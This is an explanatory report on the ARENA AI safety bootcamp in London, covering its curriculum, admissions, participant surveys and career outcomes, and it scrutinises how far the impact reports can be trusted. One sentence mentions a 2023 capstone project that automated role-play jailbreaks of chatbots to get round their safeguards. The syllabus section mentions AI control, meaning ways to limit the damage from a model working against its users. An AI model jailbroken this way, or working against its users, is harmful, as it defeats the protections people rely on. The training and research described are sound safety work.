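# Joly Scriven and ARENA's conclusions on training people for AI safety work

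## What is ARENA, and what part does Joly Scriven play in it?

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a machine learning bootcamp in London for people who want to work in technical AI safety, the research and engineering meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. About 30 people at a time spend four or five weeks in a shared office, where they write a lot of code in pairs and finish with a short research project. Callum McDougall, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, founded the programme. Joly Scriven was Operations Lead and James Hindmarch was Programme Lead for the four cohorts that ran between April 2025 and June 2026.

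After a cohort ends, ARENA publishes an impact report on how the programme went, based mainly on surveys of participants. Scriven co-wrote the first report of that period and wrote the next three. ARENA uses these reports to argue that a few weeks of intensive in-person teaching can move people into AI safety work.

### History and staff

The second cohort met for six weeks in May and June 2023 in a WeWork office at Moorgate. ARENA promised applicants it would prepare them for full-time careers as research engineers in AI safety. The course drew on Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. O'Rourke and McDougall, who wrote about that cohort, thought the main obstacle for newcomers was a lack of hands-on engineering experience. They argued that universities lagged well behind the field, and some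 participants had never encountered the transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) in their undergraduate courses.

McDougall's own profile lists about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team and a current job at Google DeepMind. McDougall, who founded ARENA, still teaches on the programme and writes new material for it.

A new team took over for the fourth cohort, in autumn 2024. Chloe Li led the programme, Hindmarch worked on the curriculum, Gracie Green handled operations and James Fox was director. The intake grew from 11 people to 33, and the course from four weeks to five. ARENA's report on that cohort opened with an advertisement for an Operations Lead. By the following April, Scriven had the job, Hindmarch had become Programme Lead and Fox had moved to an advisory role. David Quarel was Head TA (teaching assistant) for all four cohorts that followed. The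 reports describe operational work including housing, travel reimbursement and collecting daily feedback.

Authorship of the reports changed along with the staff. Scriven and Hindmarch produced ARENA's 5.0 report together. From ARENA's 6.0 report onwards, Scriven is the only named author, and Hindmarch is listed as a reviewer.

| Cohort | Dates | Participants | Report written by | Reviewed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
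| 4.0 | 2 September – 4 October 2024 | 33 | Li, Hindmarch | Fox |
| 5.0 | 28 April – 30 May 2025 | 28 | Scriven, Hindmarch | Fox |
| 6.0 | 1 September – 3 October 2025 | 27 | Scriven | Hindmarch, Fox |
| 7.0 | 5 January – 6 February 2026 | 29 | Scriven | Hindmarch |
| 8.0 | 25 May – 26 June 2026 | 26 (27 started) | Scriven | Hindmarch |
| 9.0 | 5 October – 6 November 2026 | about 30 planned | no report by early December 2026 | |

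The two people who run the course also write and check its evaluation. This is fairly common in a small organisation, but it affects how far readers can rely on the reports.

Scriven seems to have published very little else, and there is no sign of an essay, an interview or a paper. In June 2026, Scriven's page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community posts its work, listed three impact reports and three calls for applicants for ARENA. The 8.0 report came later. The reports use "we" throughout, so the opinions in them are ARENA's, and nothing public shows where Scriven's own might differ.

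### LISA

ARENA is based at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. LISA's stated purpose is to advance AI safety for the public benefit by supporting education and research. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, dates its opening to September 2023 and lists ARENA among the programmes already there. Other tenants include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Several research fellowships share the building. During ARENA 4.0 it held about 80 to 100 people.

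The two organisations have close ties. Fox was on LISA's launch team and McDougall was on its advisory board. ARENA asks participants in its surveys to rate the value of being at LISA, and Fox reviewed or edited the reports on three of the cohorts in the table.

### The five weeks

The first week, which ARENA calls week 0, is an optional course in the fundamentals of neural networks. Participants learn PyTorch, the standard software library for building these networks, and work through backpropagation, which calculates how much each of a network's internal settings contributed to an error so that training can correct it. People who already know this material can arrive a week later, so ARENA gives its length as "4-5 weeks".

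Week 1 covers transformers and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Participants build a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch, then reproduce results from well-known papers. One exercise uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which a language model will usually finish with "Mary". Participants find the parts of the network that pick out the right name and work out what each part contributes.

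Week 2 covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour wanted from it. The exercises start with classical theory, then cover two widely used methods. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead adjusts the model's behaviour directly. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and keeps each adjustment small so that training stays stable. Participants then apply PPO to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's judgements of a language model's answers. ARENA 8.0 added training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, for example to an arithmetic problem.

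In week 3, participants build LLM evaluations, or evals, which test what a large language model can do or tends to do, especially where that could be dangerous. They start with threat modelling, which means deciding what harm a test should look for and how it might come about. They then write a multiple-choice benchmark and run it on current models with Inspect, a software library from the UK's AI Security Institute. Later exercises cover agents, which are models that can use tools and act over many steps. The newest material introduces AI control, a set of methods for limiting the damage a model could do if it were working against the people using it.

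Participants spend the last week on a capstone project, a piece of research guided by staff. ARENA encourages them to choose a paper related to the course, replicate its results and extend them if they can, though it will support other well-defined ideas. One project from 2023 automated a way of persuading chatbots to play characters that ignore the chatbots' safeguards. Since ARENA 5.0 the last week has also been a careers week, because earlier participants found the end of the programme abrupt. Staff from safety organisations give talks about hiring, and participants can speak one-to-one with alumni who now work in the field.

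The syllabus has changed a good deal since 2023, when it had a chapter on training very large models and nothing on evals. ARENA 4.0 added evals. After the seventh cohort, ARENA announced the largest expansion of its material so far, including a chapter by McDougall on "alignment science", with exercises on how unwanted behaviour arises in models and how to read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

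### An ordinary day

Each morning starts with a lecture on the day's topic. Participants then work together in pairs on structured coding exercises, so each has to explain their thinking and can fill gaps in what the other knows. A pair that gets stuck can call a teaching assistant through a "summon TA" function in Slack. The work becomes more open-ended as the course goes on, and by the interpretability week, participants who have finished the core exercises can choose among many others.

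Participants eat lunch and dinner at LISA, alongside researchers and people on other programmes. ARENA 8.0 hosted at least two guest speakers a week from week 1. Before leaving, everyone fills in a two-minute feedback form. ARENA feeds the answers about pair programming into an algorithm that tries to match people with the partners they work with best.

### Getting in

Applicants fill in a form, which ARENA expects to take no more than 90 minutes, then take a coding test and finally have an online interview with a member of staff. For ARENA 8.0, applications opened on 24 February 2026 and final decisions followed about seven weeks later, on 15 April. Successful candidates then had roughly six weeks to arrange time away from work or study.

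ARENA's two main selection criteria are technical aptitude, above all skill in the programming language Python, and how likely a person is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. The second criterion exists because nearly everything on the syllabus would be just as useful for making models more capable, and ARENA acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply to both. It looks for evidence that applicants have already engaged with AI safety, and it advertises mainly where such people gather, such as its own mailing list and the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. ARENA left some details of selection out of its 4.0 report to protect later rounds.

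ARENA covers participants' travel, visas, housing and meals, so they pay almost nothing, but it does not provide a stipend. It sends them about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises, and does not consider the programme entry-level.

### What ARENA counts as success

Every report since ARENA 4.0 has judged the programme against four criteria:

1. Source high-quality participants.
2. Upskill them in machine learning for AI safety work.
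3. Integrate them into the existing AI safety community.
4. Accelerate their move into AI safety careers.

Earlier versions of the list were different. In 2023 the programme had three goals, one of which was to help participants form their own views about competing approaches to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. In the 4.0 version, the third criterion also included making AI safety look like a compelling field to work in, but that phrase no longer appeared in 5.0.

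The evidence comes mostly from two questionnaires, one before the first day and one on the last. They cover the same subjects so that ARENA can compare the answers. Some questions are multiple choice. Others ask for a rating out of 10, and on questions about skills 1 stands for a complete beginner and 10 for a complete expert. These are participants' ratings of themselves; the coding test at the selection stage has no counterpart at the end. (The 4.0 survey was built differently. It used a scale of seven for many skills and asked about them only at the end, so its skill scores do not line up with later ones.)

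Participants also answer open questions, such as what they gained most from the programme. Staff read the answers, pick out recurring themes and count how many people mention each. Someone who mentions both new friends and a better grasp of transformers is counted under two themes, so the counts can add up to more than the number of participants.

The *counterfactual effect* of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If an engineer accepted a job at a safety organisation before starting ARENA, the course had no counterfactual effect on her getting it, though she may do the work better for having attended. O'Rourke and McDougall conceded in 2023 that ARENA's counterfactual effect was hard to measure because people could learn the same skills on other programmes or online. As an indirect measure, participants estimate in the surveys how long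 they would have needed to learn the material alone.

*Signalling* is the value of being selected for a programme as evidence of ability, apart from anything learned there. If two equally skilled people apply for a research post and only one has ARENA on their CV, an employer might interview that person because ARENA chose them from several hundred candidates. The employer would be responding to the selection, and would do the same if the applicant had learned nothing in the five weeks.

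## What do participants gain from learning in person?

On the last day of ARENA, participants rate themselves roughly three points higher out of 10 in each of its main subjects than before they arrived. Because ARENA also publishes its exercises online for anyone to use, the case for bringing 30 people to London depends on how much of this improvement they would have missed, or reached much later, by studying at home.

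### Skill ratings

The table gives participants' average ratings before and after the course, from ARENA's 5.0 survey onwards.

| Cohort | Mechanistic interpretability | Reinforcement learning | LLM evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

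Ratings for evals rose most in every cohort. An average rating of 6 or 7 is still well below 10, the rating for a complete expert, so ARENA's claim that the interpretability week turned participants "from beginners into competent practitioners" seems generous. ARENA made this claim in its 7.0 report and in the previous two reports.

Participants usually report bigger gains when ARENA asks about a specific task than when it asks about a subject as a whole. In the 8.0 survey, confidence in building a DQN agent, a program that learns by deep Q-learning, rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and confidence in building a PPO agent rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Sixteen of the 26 participants ended the program rating their confidence in building a small transformer from scratch 10 out of 10. One exception was designing an eval, where confidence rose by 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 for evals as a whole.

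The task ratings are probably better evidence than the subject ratings, because "build a DQN agent" means much the same thing to everyone, while "reinforcement learning" covers anything from a first textbook to current research. However, participants have just built these things in class, with a partner and a TA nearby. A high score suggests that they feel able to do the exercise again, but it doesn't show whether they could write a different agent for a research project with nobody to ask.

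### Time to learn the material alone

In ARENA's 8.0 survey, participants estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Their average estimates were 2.6 weeks for neural network fundamentals, 2.4 for transformers and interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evals, a total of 9.6 weeks. The course covers this material in four weeks, excluding the capstone week, so by their estimates it was 2.4 times as fast as studying alone. Earlier cohorts' estimates totaled between 9.3 and 10.8 weeks.

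The time saved varies a lot by subject. On the 8.0 figures, a participant saves 2.3 weeks by learning reinforcement learning at ARENA, but only 0.3 of a week, or about a day and a half of work, by learning evals there.

Evals are therefore the weakest case for teaching in person, and have been since ARENA first taught them. From 4.0 to 8.0, participants estimated that learning the week's content alone would have taken them 1.6, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.3 weeks. After 4.0, ARENA concluded that the week needed more challenging material. After 5.0, it acknowledged that participants felt most able to get through this section by themselves, and listed it as something to improve. It accepted much the same point in its 8.0 report. Participants in that cohort often found the evals exercises less polished than earlier ones, with less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some wanted clearer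 guidance on what separates a strong eval from a weak one. Only one of the 26 chose evals as their favourite part of the course, although several of the critics thought ARENA should keep the week.

This seems to conflict with the skill ratings, which rose most for evals. Both results can be true, because a person can learn a lot in a week and still be right that they would have learned it almost as quickly at home. The before-and-after ratings therefore cannot measure what in-person teaching adds.

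Interpretability used to look like a much stronger case for learning in person. Participants in ARENA 4.0 to 7.0 estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them between 3.1 and 3.7 weeks, but the figure fell to 2.4 in 8.0. ARENA noted the fall without explaining it. Perhaps people covered less, since some participants in that cohort got only about halfway through the intended material. According to *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, the interpretability chapter held nine days of content, and even people on the in-person course attempted only some of it.

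All these estimates are guesses about something that did not happen, and ARENA does not define a week of self-study, which could mean 40 hours or a few evenings. Records of actual self-study are hard to compare with the surveys. *ARENA learning experience* reports a total of 42.7 hours of studying alone, but on an older version of the course and with some exercises left out.

### Why being there helps

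One participant in ARENA 8.0 doubted that speed was the main benefit, writing that the programme had not taught the material that much faster than self-study would have, but "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". ARENA calls this a key part of what its in-person programmes offer, and a reason to expand them. If so, the ratio of 2.4 understates the benefit for some people, because a participant who estimates ten weeks of self-study assumes they would have kept going for all ten, when many people would have stopped in the second week.

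Some participants had already tried studying alone. One person in ARENA's 5.0 cohort had started the material at home and was losing momentum after a week. Hindmarch has written that people generally struggle to work through the exercises by themselves, in a reply to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a LessWrong post by a former participant and TA who wants ARENA to replace most of its exercises with short research projects. Another reader of the proposal pointed out that someone who spent one day a fortnight on the exercises would need most of a year to finish them. The former TA thought people could skip much of the material, but agreed that participants work much harder at ARENA than they otherwise would. This concession is more persuasive than praise in an exit survey because it comes from someone arguing that the course should change.

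Participants can also get help quickly from a partner or a TA. People working alone have neither and, according to the self-study guide, should expect to struggle more often and for longer. Participants in ARENA's 5.0 cohort said their partners filled gaps in their knowledge of PyTorch. One participant in the 6.0 cohort found that a TA sometimes only had to listen while they talked through a problem.

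ARENA writes that pair programming divided opinion more than anything else in ARENA 8.0, but describes only the views of people who liked it, many of whom called it the most valuable format for the course. It would be useful to know what the others disliked, because pair programming is the hardest part of the method to reproduce through self-study.

Then there is LISA itself. Participants give the shared office higher scores than the teaching in every cohort:

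| Cohort | Value of being at LISA | Teaching quality | Overall enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 9.4 | 8.7 | 8.8 |

Many of the comments behind these scores are about chance meetings, especially over lunch and dinner, which someone watching the same lectures at home would miss. A participant in ARENA's 4.0 cohort met a team from another programme doing research very similar to their own. A 6.0 participant who had hoped to find collaborators felt that LISA had given them access to Britain's interpretability research community outside universities. Participants in 8.0 repeatedly told ARENA that they learned most about the wider field over shared meals.

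The scores are less informative than they look. In ARENA 7.0, 26 of the 29 participants gave LISA 10 out of 10 and the other three gave it 9, so there was almost no room for a higher score. The question also covers several things at once, because ARENA asked how far being in person at the LISA offices improved the participant's experience. Someone who would have been just as happy with the same group in any other office could still reasonably answer 10.

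### Crowding, commuting and rushed lectures

The 8.0 cohort was more divided. Twenty-one of its 26 members gave LISA a perfect score, but the overall average was 9.4, so the other five must have averaged about 7. Four participants told ARENA that the office had become crowded enough to affect their concentration, mentioning noise and talks held right beside the main working area. Others enjoyed the bustle. The crowding is hard to avoid because much of it comes from the researchers who make LISA worth visiting.

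Housing matters too. ARENA housed the 8.0 cohort in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes door to door from the office, in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves. Several participants thought a closer venue would have brought the group together more. Participants in 4.0 had made similar complaints about travel, and some said housing problems had affected their learning. The 7.0 cohort all stayed in one building near LISA and praised the chance to get to know each other there. That cohort also gave the highest scores for LISA and for overall enjoyment. The groups differed in other ways, so housing may not explain the scores, but the pattern fits what participants say about the value of informal time together.

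The most substantial criticism of the teaching in 8.0 was about the morning lectures, and around ten of the 26 participants raised it in some form. Several found the lectures rushed, particularly in reinforcement learning, and a few thought the slides were too dense. About as many participants praised the lectures, and one called them the most useful part of the day. Participants suggested that ARENA lengthen the lectures by cutting pair-programming time, or ask people to read the material first and keep the session for questions. Six wanted a longer programme, mostly to consolidate what they had learned, and nobody wanted a shorter one.

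### The most valuable gain

Participants in 4.0 most often said that the most valuable thing they gained was meeting talented and like-minded people. ARENA took this as a strong reason to run the programme in person. In 8.0, the most common answer was machine learning skills and knowledge, with 18 of the 39 mentions ARENA counted, followed by personal connections with 12.

It would be easy to read this as a steady move from people to skills, but the cohorts in between do not support that. Skills came first in 5.0, connections in 6.0 and skills again in 7.0. The published percentages are also misleading, because ARENA divided by the number of respondents in its 5.0 report and by the number of mentions in later ones. Dividing by respondents throughout gives a fairer comparison:

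- **Skills:** 13 of 23 people in 5.0 (57%), 11 of 26 in 6.0 (42%), 14 of 29 in 7.0 (48%) and 18 of 26 in 8.0 (69%).
- **Connections:** 9 of 23 people in 5.0 (39%), 14 of 26 in 6.0 (54%), 12 of 29 in 7.0 (41%) and 12 of 26 in 8.0 (46%).

Participants mentioned skills unusually often in ARENA's 8.0 survey, while mentions of connections stayed within a fairly narrow range across the surveys. Mentions of confidence to take on technical AI safety work fell sharply, from 13 in the 6.0 survey and 12 in the 7.0 survey to five in 8.0. With groups this small, the order can change because of a few people's answers or a staff member's decision about whether to count an answer as skills or confidence.

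ARENA's 5.0 report says that 96% of responses named either technical skills or relationships as the most valuable gain, but this does not follow from its figures. ARENA seems to have added the 57% who named skills to the 39% who named relationships, which is correct only if nobody named both. Its method allows one person to count under several themes, and the report quotes a participant whose most valuable gain was experience of machine learning coding and connections with other participants. If ARENA counted that person under both themes, the true figure is at most 21 of 23, or 91%. If all nine people who named relationships also named skills, it is 57%.

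Participants may also answer differently after they leave. One former participant replied to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* after completing MATS, a larger fellowship that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. They said the most valuable things ARENA gave them were confidence, the validation of getting in, relationships, and the people and environment at LISA. They admired the exercises but doubted that much of the benefit came from the teaching itself. This is only one person's view, but they have since had the chance to try the skills out in research.

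### How far to trust the surveys

The biggest gap in the evidence is that ARENA has no comparison group of people who missed out on the course and rated the same skills five weeks apart. Some of them would have improved anyway, through a job, a degree or their own study, and the surveys cannot separate this progress from what the course added. A group who worked through the same exercises at home would be even more useful, because ARENA could then see how much they learned and how many finished.

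The ratings also depend on people judging themselves. O'Rourke and McDougall saw this problem in 2023 and planned to measure learning in other ways, such as assessing capstone projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. The reports from 4.0 to 8.0 contain no such scores, which makes it hard to compare cohorts. Participants in 7.0 rated their ability to build a DQN agent at 6.1 before the course, while those in 8.0 rated theirs at 3.3, although 8.0 had far more applicants per place. ARENA suspects that the many doctoral researchers from other fields in 8.0 were especially aware of what they did not know. That is plausible, but it would mean the ratings partly reflect how modest participants are.

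The timing makes this worse, because participants answer on the last day, after five intense weeks with people they have come to like. The staff who taught them also collect the answers, which gives them more reason to be kind. An organiser of ARBOx, a two-week course in Oxford based on ARENA's material, warned in the discussion of the proposal that self-reports at the end of a programme can mislead. ARBOx was running a follow-up after six months. In the same discussion, Hindmarch defended ARENA's surveys as a record of improvement at concrete tasks that matter in research, but accepted that nobody can measure the programme's effect definitively. Most of the weaknesses described here are visible only because ARENA publishes so much. Hindmarch wished that other programmes would publish similar reports, and the critic agreed.

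ARENA's 6.0 report raised a further problem with self-ratings. As participants learned more, some realised how little they had known at the start. Suppose someone rates herself at 5 in reinforcement learning, decides in the second week that 3 would have been fairer, and finishes at 7. The surveys record a gain of two points, when she gained four. ARENA linked this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves.

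From 7.0 onwards, ARENA asked participants on the last day how accurately they had judged their knowledge five weeks earlier. In 7.0, roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low or about right. In 8.0, most said their first ratings had been broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and only two thought they had overestimated. ARENA had worried about the opposite pattern. People who first rate themselves too low appear to gain more than they really do, so the 8.0 figures are more likely to exaggerate progress than to hide it, though the question does not show by how much. ARENA could find out by asking participants on the last day to rate their starting skills again.

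The reports also contain some small errors. ARENA gave the 6.0 cohort's enjoyment score as 8.9 in that cohort's own report but 8.7 in the next one. The 6.0 report has two different starting averages for interpretability (3.4 and 3.7) and for evals (3.9 and 4.2). The lower figure in each case matches the one for 5.0, so someone may have copied the passage without updating it. The same report describes a teaching score of 8.7 as ARENA's highest, then mentions the 9.3 from 5.0 a few lines later. In the 4.0 report, ARENA put the total self-study time at 10.2 weeks, but its weekly figures add up to 10.8. The final interpretability figure for 8.0 is 6.4 in ARENA's summary and 6.3 in the body of the report. These errors are too small to affect the overall pattern, but differences of a few tenths of a point between cohorts mean little.

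## Where do participants go after the programme?

On the last day of each cohort, ARENA asks participants whether they have a job in AI safety or are looking for one. Across ARENA 4.0 to 8.0, 22 of 143 people had a confirmed full-time job starting within four months. At least 11 of them had the offer before the course began, so ARENA can have led to at most half of these jobs.

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time posts | In hiring processes | Applying or planning to apply |
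|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | 4 | not reported | 24 |
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 8 | not reported | 19 (13 applying, 6 planning) |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 23 (15 applying, 8 planning) |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 25 (14 applying, 11 planning) |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 13 (8 applying, 5 planning) |

The categories sometimes overlap. In 6.0, for example, one of the four people with a post was still applying for others or planning to. For 7.0, ARENA reports 24 people applying or planning to apply in its summary and 25 in the body of the report. The lower figure is probably right, because adding the four people in hiring processes and the one who worked on alignment part-time and did not want to go full-time gives 29.

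"Full-time posts" also include PhD places. Most of the eight people in 5.0 were going to be research scientists or doctoral students.

### Offers that came before the course

All six people with posts in ARENA 8.0 had their offers before they arrived. ARENA mentions this in brackets in its summary, but in the careers section it mentions this only in a footnote and describes the cohort's results in the main text as "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool". Most of the eight people in 5.0 also had their offers already. ARENA says they came largely because the course would help them do those jobs better. That may well be a benefit, but ARENA doesn't measure how well anyone does their job afterwards.

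The timing is less clear for the other two cohorts. ARENA describes four people in 6.0 as having offers to start or continue full-time safety work, so some may have had their jobs before the course. It has not said when the four people in 4.0 got their offers. If all eight of these offers came during the course, along with three of those in 5.0, ARENA could be responsible for 11 jobs among 143 people, or about 8%, though the true figure is probably lower.

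The number of posts seems to depend heavily on whom ARENA admits. The two cohorts that reported the most posts were 5.0, where eight people were already alignment researchers, and 8.0, where eight came from safety work or fellowships. ARENA counted only one alignment researcher in 6.0 and three safety researchers in 7.0, which had many mid-career software engineers hoping to change fields. ARENA's categories vary between reports, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a high number of posts at the end of the programme may mostly reflect how well connected the cohort was at the start.

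The timing of the last survey can also make ARENA look worse than it is. If employers take about seven weeks to choose someone, as ARENA did for 8.0, a participant who discovered a job opening in the second week would still be waiting to hear back when they filled in the survey.

Hiring processes that began because of the course are therefore more relevant to ARENA's effect than confirmed posts. At least two people in 6.0, one in 7.0 and two in 8.0 were in such processes, and another in 6.0 had found a part-time safety role because of the programme, for a total of at least six people out of 82. These people made the connection to ARENA themselves. They are well placed to know how they heard about a job, but not whether they would have found a similar one later.

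ARENA's 8.0 report calls the two people from that cohort "counterfactual placements". This is a mistake, because they had only started hiring processes, and many people who start one are turned down. ARENA expected to know more over the following months, but it does not seem to have published an update by early December 2026.

Even a reliable placement rate cannot distinguish a programme that gets people into the right role sooner from one that reaches people who would never have found the field, as the EA Forum post *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out. Suppose two ARENA participants join the same safety organisation in the same month. One had been planning the move for years and would have made it by the following spring anyway, while the other would have stayed in web development. They count equally in a placement rate, but ARENA gave the field a few extra months of work from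 the first and perhaps a whole career from the second. The post quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety course, making a similar point about students who sign up because they are already interested. This applies especially to ARENA, which selects people partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety.

### Confidence that AI safety is the right field

ARENA also asks participants, before and after the programme, how confident they are that AI safety is the right field for them. Since ARENA 5.0, it has reported how far they feel the programme left them in a stronger position to work in technical AI safety.

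| Cohort | Confidence in the field, before → after | In a stronger position |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 7.7 → 8.2 | not reported |
| ARENA 5.0 | 7.9 → 8.4 | 8.9 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 7.7 → 8.4 | 8.7 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 8.3 → 8.7 | 9.1 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 7.4 → 8.7 | 8.6 |

The rise of 1.3 points in 8.0 is the largest, but that cohort started lower than 7.0 and finished at the same level. Eighteen of its 26 members said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the course, and four of them called the change significant. On the last day, participants in 7.0 felt most strongly that ARENA had improved their position, although theirs is the only cohort for which ARENA reported no confirmed posts.

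ARENA takes the rise in confidence as a sign that the programme lets people test whether the work suits them. It also argues that finding out the work does not suit them would be "an equally useful outcome". There is a good case for this, since an engineer who discovers in five weeks that she dislikes safety research avoids giving up her job for it and leaves a place on a later fellowship for somebody else. In ARENA 4.0, two participants became less sure that the field was right for them. ARENA wrote that it expected a few people to lose confidence, because this would confirm that the material was challenging enough to be a proper test.

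ARENA counts both results as success, so no answer to this question could count against the programme. A rise in the average is also weak evidence that people have learned whether they are suited to the work, because five weeks among friendly people who care about AI safety could make almost anyone more enthusiastic, including someone who will be unhappy in the job. Few participants seem to change their minds in the other direction. The only person in 8.0 who was not planning to pursue a role in alignment wanted to work where AI safety meets biosecurity. ARENA would learn more by asking the same people a year later whether they were still in the field and glad to be there.

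### Known destinations

When it invited applications for 7.0, ARENA listed some of the places earlier participants had gone. Several had joined the research fellowships MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal. Others had become safety engineers at Apollo Research, the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models. Some had founded their own AI safety organisations.

These are respected places to work, but the list has no numbers, so it could describe half of all participants or a dozen people. As one would expect of an advertisement, it also leaves out anyone who went into independent research, stayed at university or returned to an ordinary software job.

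One participant, Liza Tennant, attended ARENA 5.0 in spring 2025 and had joined Google DeepMind as a researcher by the time she spoke to the 6.0 cohort that autumn. She returned to speak at 7.0 and 8.0. Tennant already had a doctorate from University College London and specialised in reinforcement learning when she came to the course, and she knew the subject well enough to be a guest speaker for her own cohort during reinforcement learning week. ARENA may have helped her get the job, or do it better, but its reports don't show how much.

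ARENA does not seem to have published any systematic follow-up of its alumni. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its former fellows about where they worked and what part the programme had played, and 123 replied. MATS warns that people chose whether to answer, that the replies came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of what MATS did for them are subjective. A similar ARENA survey would have the same weaknesses, but would still provide much more information about careers than a form filled in on the programme's last afternoon.

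Data from the fellowships could show how many of their members came through ARENA. The closest available source is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. ARENA was not one of the nine, but Clay recorded other programmes listed on the profiles. Of the 218 MATS profiles, seven (about 3%) showed a direct move between ARENA and MATS. Only two other programmes had more links with MATS.

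The figure of seven is probably too low, because the profiles cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay notes that people are much less likely to list the less senior programmes. Someone who lists MATS may leave out a five-week bootcamp. Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni from the nine fellowships still worked in AI safety, but this was a quick estimate made without a formal definition of AI safety work. There is no equivalent estimate for ARENA.

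MATS asks applicants about their previous involvement in AI safety, so it ought to have better information. But its *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, which analyses about 2,200 fellowship applications, gives no figure for ARENA. The application form also mistakenly swapped the detailed questions about research programmes with those about structured courses. These are probably the questions that would have identified ARENA's alumni.

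### Applicants who narrowly missed out

A more direct way to find out what ARENA adds is to follow the people it almost admitted. Hindmarch mentioned in the discussion of *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that ARENA had done this and found that attending made a difference for people on the margin of selection. ARENA has not published the comparison, so readers don't know how large the effect was, how many people were compared or what ARENA counted as a good outcome.

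Suppose ARENA ranks its applicants and has 30 places. The people ranked 28th and 33rd are probably about equally capable and keen, and one awkward question in the coding test could have reversed their positions. If people just above the line are much more likely to work in AI safety two years later than people just below it, getting in probably made the difference. Comparing everyone who attended with everyone who was rejected would be much less informative, because ARENA tries to choose the applicants who are most likely to succeed anyway.

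However, people who get in receive the teaching, the contacts at LISA and a line on their CV all together. Hindmarch acknowledged that signalling could explain the effect ARENA found. In that case the 28th applicant has a job they would not otherwise have had, but the field has gained very little, because someone just as good would have filled the post.

Only a handful of applicants are close to the admission cutoff in each round, so ARENA would need to combine several cohorts to get a meaningful result. Some rejected applicants will apply again or join a similar programme, which makes ARENA's effect look smaller. A result for people near the cutoff also may not hold for the strongest participants, who might have found safety jobs without help.

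ARENA could learn more about signalling by following people who won a place but did not attend. There were 26 of them between 5.0 and 8.0, although three had deferred from 6.0 to 7.0. The rest had passed the same selection process and could tell employers so, but missed the teaching and the five weeks at LISA. If they did as well as the people who attended, that would suggest the course itself added little. The test would be imperfect, since people turn down places for reasons that also affect their careers. For example, one person in the 6.0 round declined because they had taken another job.

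### What ARENA costs

A reader commenting on ARENA's 4.0 report congratulated the team but asked it to share at least some information about its funding, because they could not compare the programme with other training programmes without knowing how much money had gone into it. The reader also questioned ARENA's description of the course as a "comparatively low-cost" way for people to test their fit. Five weeks with all expenses paid did not seem especially cheap to them compared with a hackathon run by Apart, another AI safety organisation.

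ARENA replied that it was confident its in-person programme was among the most cost-effective in technical AI safety training. It argued that because it was selective, every participant had the potential to contribute, and that each additional participant cost relatively little because it paid for travel and accommodation but not a stipend. It thought the results were strong, since four of 33 people had moved straight into safety roles, 24 more were pursuing them, and only two had decided against the field. It added that hackathons served a different purpose because they could be a useful first taste, while ARENA offered four weeks of thorough training and a week-long project.

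The last point is fair, but the reply included no sums of money. It was also about the cost of one more participant, which is not what the reader wanted to know. Once ARENA has hired its staff and written its exercises, adding a person may require only a flight, a bed and some meals, but a funder deciding whether to pay for the whole programme has to cover the staff as well. Low attrition is a good sign for a training course, but it makes ARENA harder to defend as a test of fit, because it means few people learn that they should do something else.

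A second reader found a public grant of £245,895 and asked whether it had paid for that cohort. They were also impressed that four people could complete hiring processes within four weeks. They wondered whether the employers were based at LISA, and what would have happened without ARENA. Nobody in the thread answered either question.

The grant came from Open Philanthropy, ARENA's main funder, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025. If it paid only for ARENA 4.0, the cost was about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants. Open Philanthropy did not name a cohort in the grant notice, but the dates fit, because it updated the amount in August 2024 and the cohort started on 2 September.

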